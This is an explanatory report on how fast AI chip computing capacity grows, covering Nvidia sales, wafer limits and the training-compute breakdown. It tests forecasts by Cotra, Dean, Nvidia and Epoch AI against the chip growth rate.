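In the year to the third quarter of 2024, the number of chips rose 2.7-fold, but the average chip became slightly less powerful. A quarter of that year's chips were H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market that counts as 0.15 H100s. A year later, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but their total capacity was almost three times as large because most customers had switched to Blackwell.

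Over the three years, the number of chips grew 1.67-fold a year and the capacity per chip grew 1.90-fold, so total capacity grew about 3.18-fold a year. Growth of 90 percent a year in capacity per chip is well above any lasting trend. The period begins just before customers switched to the H100 and ends just after they switched to Blackwell, so it includes two new generations in three years. Between the releases of the A100 in 2020 and the B300 in 2025, 8-bit speed rose eightfold, or about 52 percent a year.

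The split between growth in the number of chips and growth in capacity per chip also depends on what counts as a chip. A Blackwell package has two dies, so Nvidia used about 1.92 million dies in the third quarter of 2025. The number of dies grew 2.06-fold a year, and the capacity of each grew 1.55-fold. Total growth is the same as when counting packages, but more of it comes from quantity.

A longer record comes from the 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues. They collected data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each of which had at least 1 percent of the leading system's computing performance when it started up. The data set covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. However, their growth rates are for the leading systems, which are harder for companies to keep secret than small ones.

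The performance of those leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per system grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of the study. The performance of each chip also grew about 1.6-fold a year, so more chips and better chips contributed about equally to the overall growth (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56).

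Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months (about 1.9-fold growth a year). Performance per dollar therefore grew about 33 percent a year, and most of the growth in performance came from higher spending.

The largest individual supercomputers have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, and worldwide sales of all AI chips have grown at the same rate since 2024. The match is partly a coincidence, because the periods differ and a company can build a larger supercomputer by putting more of its chips in one place, which doesn't change the world total.

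### Why wafer capacity grows so slowly

Chip factories measure their capacity in wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which they make many dies at once. In June 2025 the industry association SEMI projected that the world's capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in general use, would grow 7 percent a year from the end of 2024, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month by 2028 (SEMI, 2025).

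At 7 percent a year, capacity takes more than ten years to double. Capacity at the most advanced factories, which make chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer, is growing about twice as fast. SEMI expected it to rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14 percent a year, which is still far below the growth rate of AI computing.

A wafer count measures how much silicon factories can process, not how much computing the finished chips can do. A wafer of simple chips for cars counts the same as a wafer of AI chips. If a new generation of technology doubles the number of transistors on each wafer, the wafer count doesn't change.

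But better chips explain only part of the gap. A B300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but it uses two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die. Each die is therefore only about 26 percent faster, and each wafer provides about 26 percent more computing capacity if the same share of dies works. The larger cause is that AI chips take up more of the world's wafers. Nvidia used 8.7 times as many dies for its AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 as three years earlier.

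It could do this without a similar expansion of the factories because AI chips started from a very small share of factory output. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's largest. Nvidia sold 888,000 Blackwell packages in the third quarter of 2025, which needed about 1.8 million working dies. If every die worked, making them would take about 10,000 wafers a month. SEMI expected advanced factories to have a capacity of 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, so Blackwell used about 1 percent of that capacity, or 2 percent if half the dies were defective.

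The supply of AI computing can't keep growing indefinitely by using a larger share of advanced wafer capacity. If AI chips started with 2 percent of that capacity and the number of wafers used for them doubled every year, while total advanced capacity grew 14 percent a year, they would need all of it after about seven years. After that, growth would be limited to increases in advanced wafer capacity and computing per wafer. With 14 percent more wafers and 50 percent more computing per wafer each year, the supply of AI computing would grow 71 percent a year, less than half the current rate of 150 percent.

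## What difference does the rate make to AI forecasts?

A forecast of AI progress for the next few years changes little if chips improve 36 percent a year instead of 50, as long as companies keep buying many more of them. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models. A chip gain of 50 percent a year accounts for about a quarter of that growth. The chip rate matters much more in forecasts that cover decades or assume spending will level off.

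### How chip speed enters training compute

Training compute is the product of four factors:

training compute = peak speed per chip × number of chips × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. Nvidia's B300 chip has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. If a company trains a model on 10,000 of these chips for 10 million seconds (116 days) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is 2.5 × 10^15 × 10^4 × 10^7 × 0.4, or 10^26 operations.

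Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Because the factors behind this growth multiply, each one's share is calculated with logarithms. A 50 percent annual gain in chip computing capacity accounts for ln 1.5 ÷ ln 5, or 25 percent, of the fivefold growth and 27 percent of the 4.4-fold growth.

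The table assumes that chip computing capacity grows 50 percent a year and uses Epoch AI's estimates for running time, utilisation and the total. The number of chips has to account for the rest.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.5 times | 25% |
| Running time | 1.4 times | 21% |
| Utilisation | 1.1 times | 6% |
| Number of chips | 2.2 times | 48% |
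| Training compute | 5 times | 100% |

An older breakdown by Epoch AI gives a similar result, with more chips accounting for 40 percent of the growth among the top ten models and 48 percent among the top five. Running time may have contributed more over a longer period, because Epoch AI puts its share since 2018 at about a third.

If chips improved by only 36 percent a year, their share of the growth in training compute would fall to 19 percent. Epoch AI estimates total training compute separately, so its estimate of past growth would stay the same, and the lower chip rate would mean that companies had used more chips. A forecaster who simply extends the fivefold trend therefore doesn't need a chip rate, but one who builds the forecast from the four factors does. The effect on that forecast is small at first. With chips at 36 percent and the other factors unchanged, training compute grows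 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 18 months instead of 17. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 2.7.

The other factors can't all keep growing at these rates. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, the length beyond which they stop making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster.

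Spending matters even more. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, while training compute has grown fivefold, so computing per dollar has grown about 43 percent a year (5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43). If budgets stopped growing, training compute could grow only as fast as computing per dollar. A tenfold increase would then take 5.7 years at 50 percent a year and 7.5 years at 36 percent.

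### The rates behind three forecasts

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when companies or governments could afford to train a transformative AI model, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her biological anchors report estimates the necessary computing from six comparisons with biology, such as how much computing a brain does while a person grows up. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* summarises the rest of the forecast as guesses about hardware price-performance, algorithms and willingness to spend.

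Cotra measured hardware by operations per dollar, starting at 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She assumed this would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32 percent a year, up to a maximum of 10^24. At that rate a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2025. At 50 percent a year it would buy 25,000 times as much, and the thousandfold gain would arrive in 2042, eight years earlier. Her forecast date would move by less than eight years, because spending grows and algorithms improve in her model too.

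Her estimate of the computing needed for training is far less certain than the chip rate. It spans more than 20 powers of ten, whereas raising the growth rate from 32 to 50 percent for 25 years adds only 1.4 powers of ten.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) in a tournament called the XPT. Their median forecasts imply that computing per dollar doubles every 4.1 years, or grows 18 percent a year. Even their most aggressive forecasts imply a doubling time of 2.6 years, slightly longer than Cotra's. Her rate is closer to the record so far, since most recent estimates for GPUs lie between 30 and 50 percent.

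But the two forecasts differed more on spending. Cotra assumed the most expensive training run by 2025 would cost $1 billion, while the superforecasters' median was $35 million. That is a 29-fold gap, and the difference between their hardware rates would take about 31 years to have as large an effect.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how Cotra's forecast turned out. It describes how a critic, Crox, used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to check the forecast. Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), as had Tom Davidson in a later forecast of the same kind.

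The third forecast is from *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. Dean multiplied 1.35-fold annual growth in performance per square millimetre of chip by 1.65-fold annual growth in the total area of AI chips produced. The leading company's share of the stock would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing would grow 3.4-fold a year.

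If performance per area grew 50 percent a year instead of 35, the world's stock would be about a third larger by the end of 2027 and would reach ten times its March 2025 level about four months sooner. The rate has to be per area because the forecast multiplies it by the growth in chip area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per area would rise 2.5 times over three years. Using the sixfold gain instead would give growth of 82 percent a year per chip. Multiplying that by the growth in chip area would count the extra silicon twice, and the world's stock would appear to triple each year.

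Rubin's actual speed equals that of about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and nine in 8-bit. If its silicon area matches Dean's assumption, performance per area grew 19 percent a year in 16-bit and 55 percent in 8-bit. Dean's 35 percent is between the two.

The projection for the total has held up fairly well. Dean expected a stock equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's sales data add up to 16.5 million by the end of September that year. Growth since then seems to have been somewhat faster than Dean expected, at about 2.6-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

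Dean's figures also provide a rough check on Cotra's starting point. They put the full cost of owning an H100's worth of computing at $25,000 in 2025. At 40 percent utilisation over three years, that hardware would perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar, almost four times her figure for that year. That gap equals about five years of progress at the rate she assumed.

Performance per area should become more important to the growth of the world's computing stock after 2027. Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow the growth in chip area from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Gains in performance per area would then account for 57 percent of the stock's growth on a logarithmic scale, up from 37 percent. Leading companies also can't increase their share of the stock indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that once their share is much larger, their growth will depend more directly on how much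 computing the whole industry produces.

### Nvidia's forecast of 1,000 times by 2025

In slides from 2017, Nvidia put the growth of GPU computing at "1.5X per year" and forecast a thousandfold gain by 2025, without naming a starting chip or year. A gain that large takes 17 years at 50 percent a year, so the most natural starting point is 2008, soon after Nvidia opened its GPUs to general-purpose programming.

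Nvidia may instead have meant the gap between GPUs and ordinary processors, whose single-thread speed grows 1.1-fold a year in the same chart. That gap would take 22 years to reach 1,000-fold, so it would have started growing in about 2003, when processor growth slowed. Nobody can test this interpretation properly, because the chart's two lines measure different things.

The version that starts in 2008 is easier to check. The table uses the speeds in Epoch AI's chip data and ends with the B300 of August 2025.

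| First chip | Measure | Speed of first chip | Speed of B300 | Gain | Gain at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 280, 2008 | FP32 on ordinary cores | 0.62 trillion FLOP/s | 80 trillion | 129 times | 1,060 times |
| GTX 280, 2008 | FP32, then FP16 on tensor cores | 0.62 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 4,000 times | 1,060 times |
| V100, 2017 | FP32 on ordinary cores | 16 trillion | 80 trillion | 5 times | 27 times |
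| V100, 2017 | FP16 on tensor cores | 120 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 21 times | 27 times |

Nvidia fell short of the forecast by a factor of about eight if performance is measured in FP32 on ordinary cores throughout, but beat it by a factor of four if the gain includes the move to 16-bit tensor cores. Both results are defensible because the slides don't specify a number format and most AI developers made that move.

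The last two rows cover only the years after Nvidia made the forecast. Tensor-core speed came fairly close to the predicted path, partly because the B300 has a second die. Ordinary FP32 speed grew only 22 percent a year. A thousandfold gain starting from 2017 would have required growth of 137 percent a year, and speed in any fixed number format grew much more slowly than that.

### A physical limit for GPUs

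Forecasts for the 2030s also depend on whether chips can keep improving at all. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster if their transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of an atom. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and measures FP32 speed without tensor cores. Transistor size and the number of cores explain nearly all the progress. The number of cores alone explains 94 percent of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale.

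The forecast works as follows:

1. Transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they reach a limit. The model draws this limit at random from a range that starts near 0.7 nanometres and lies mostly below 3.
2. The number of cores keeps growing after that, as designers build each core from fewer transistors.
3. This also stops when a core has about as few transistors as it can work with. The lowest number in the data is 600,000, compared with about 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning.
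4. The model converts transistor size and the number of cores into a speed, and repeats the whole calculation 1,000 times with different limits.

The median forecast dates are 2030 for reaching the limit on transistor size and 2033 for reaching the limit on cores. Progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at a speed of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second).

Some chips have already entered that range. Epoch AI's data list AMD's MI300X of 2023 at 160 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and the Chinese company Biren's BR100 of 2022 at 260 trillion. However, both combine several dies, and the model doesn't include die size as a separate factor. The fastest single-die Nvidia chips in the data, from late 2022, reach 91 trillion. Starting from that speed, chips would reach the top of the range in 2032 if they improved by 28 percent a year, Epoch AI's rate for FP32, and in late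 2028 if they improved by 50 percent a year.

The B300 is slower than those 2022 chips in FP32, even with two dies. Nvidia now uses much of the chip for tensor cores, so the lower speed isn't a sign that the company has reached a physical limit. FP32 speed on ordinary cores could therefore level off early while AI chips continue to improve. The model also leaves out designs that stack circuits in three dimensions, which could raise the limit. It assumes that transistors will keep shrinking as fast as they did before 2021, which may be too optimistic.

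Epoch AI converts the final speed into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming a chip lasts three years. This looks like a mistake. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years does about 10^22 operations in total, so the figure would be right only if the chip cost one dollar. At a price of $1,000, the limit would be about 10^19 to 10^20 operations per dollar, at least 10,000 times lower than the maximum in Cotra's forecast. Cotra's maximum also allows for more specialised hardware and cheaper production, but the gain from those would have to be very large.

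If chip speed stopped growing and the other three factors in training compute kept their current rates, training compute would still grow 3.3-fold a year. Companies would have to pay for nearly all of that growth with larger budgets.

### Algorithms and research compute

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If these algorithms cut the number of operations to a third each year, for example, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and a 50 percent gain in chip capacity would account for only 15 percent of that growth.

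In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with data on how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the recent growth in capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than in the 10,000-chip example above. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

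The statement covers most of the year's models, but not all. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

Anthropic also says that outsiders have tended to overestimate the computing behind its models. If the same is true of other companies, Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate is too high. If the newest models used a third of the estimated amount and the estimates for 2020 were correct, computing would have grown about 4.2-fold a year over six years. The share of that growth from a 50 percent annual chip gain would then be 28 percent instead of 25 percent.

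According to Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. The gain came from later training, which also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

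speed of software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same number of chips and researchers, a 50 percent gain in chip speed would make software progress about 20 percent faster, and a 36 percent gain would make it 15 percent faster. These estimates come from a formula with assumed exponents, but they illustrate how better chips can speed up algorithmic progress as well as individual training runs. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50 percent once growth in research compute is included.

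The effects of algorithms and hardware are also hard to separate because some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested the method only on the large run would attribute the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, although developers couldn't have achieved it without the extra computing.
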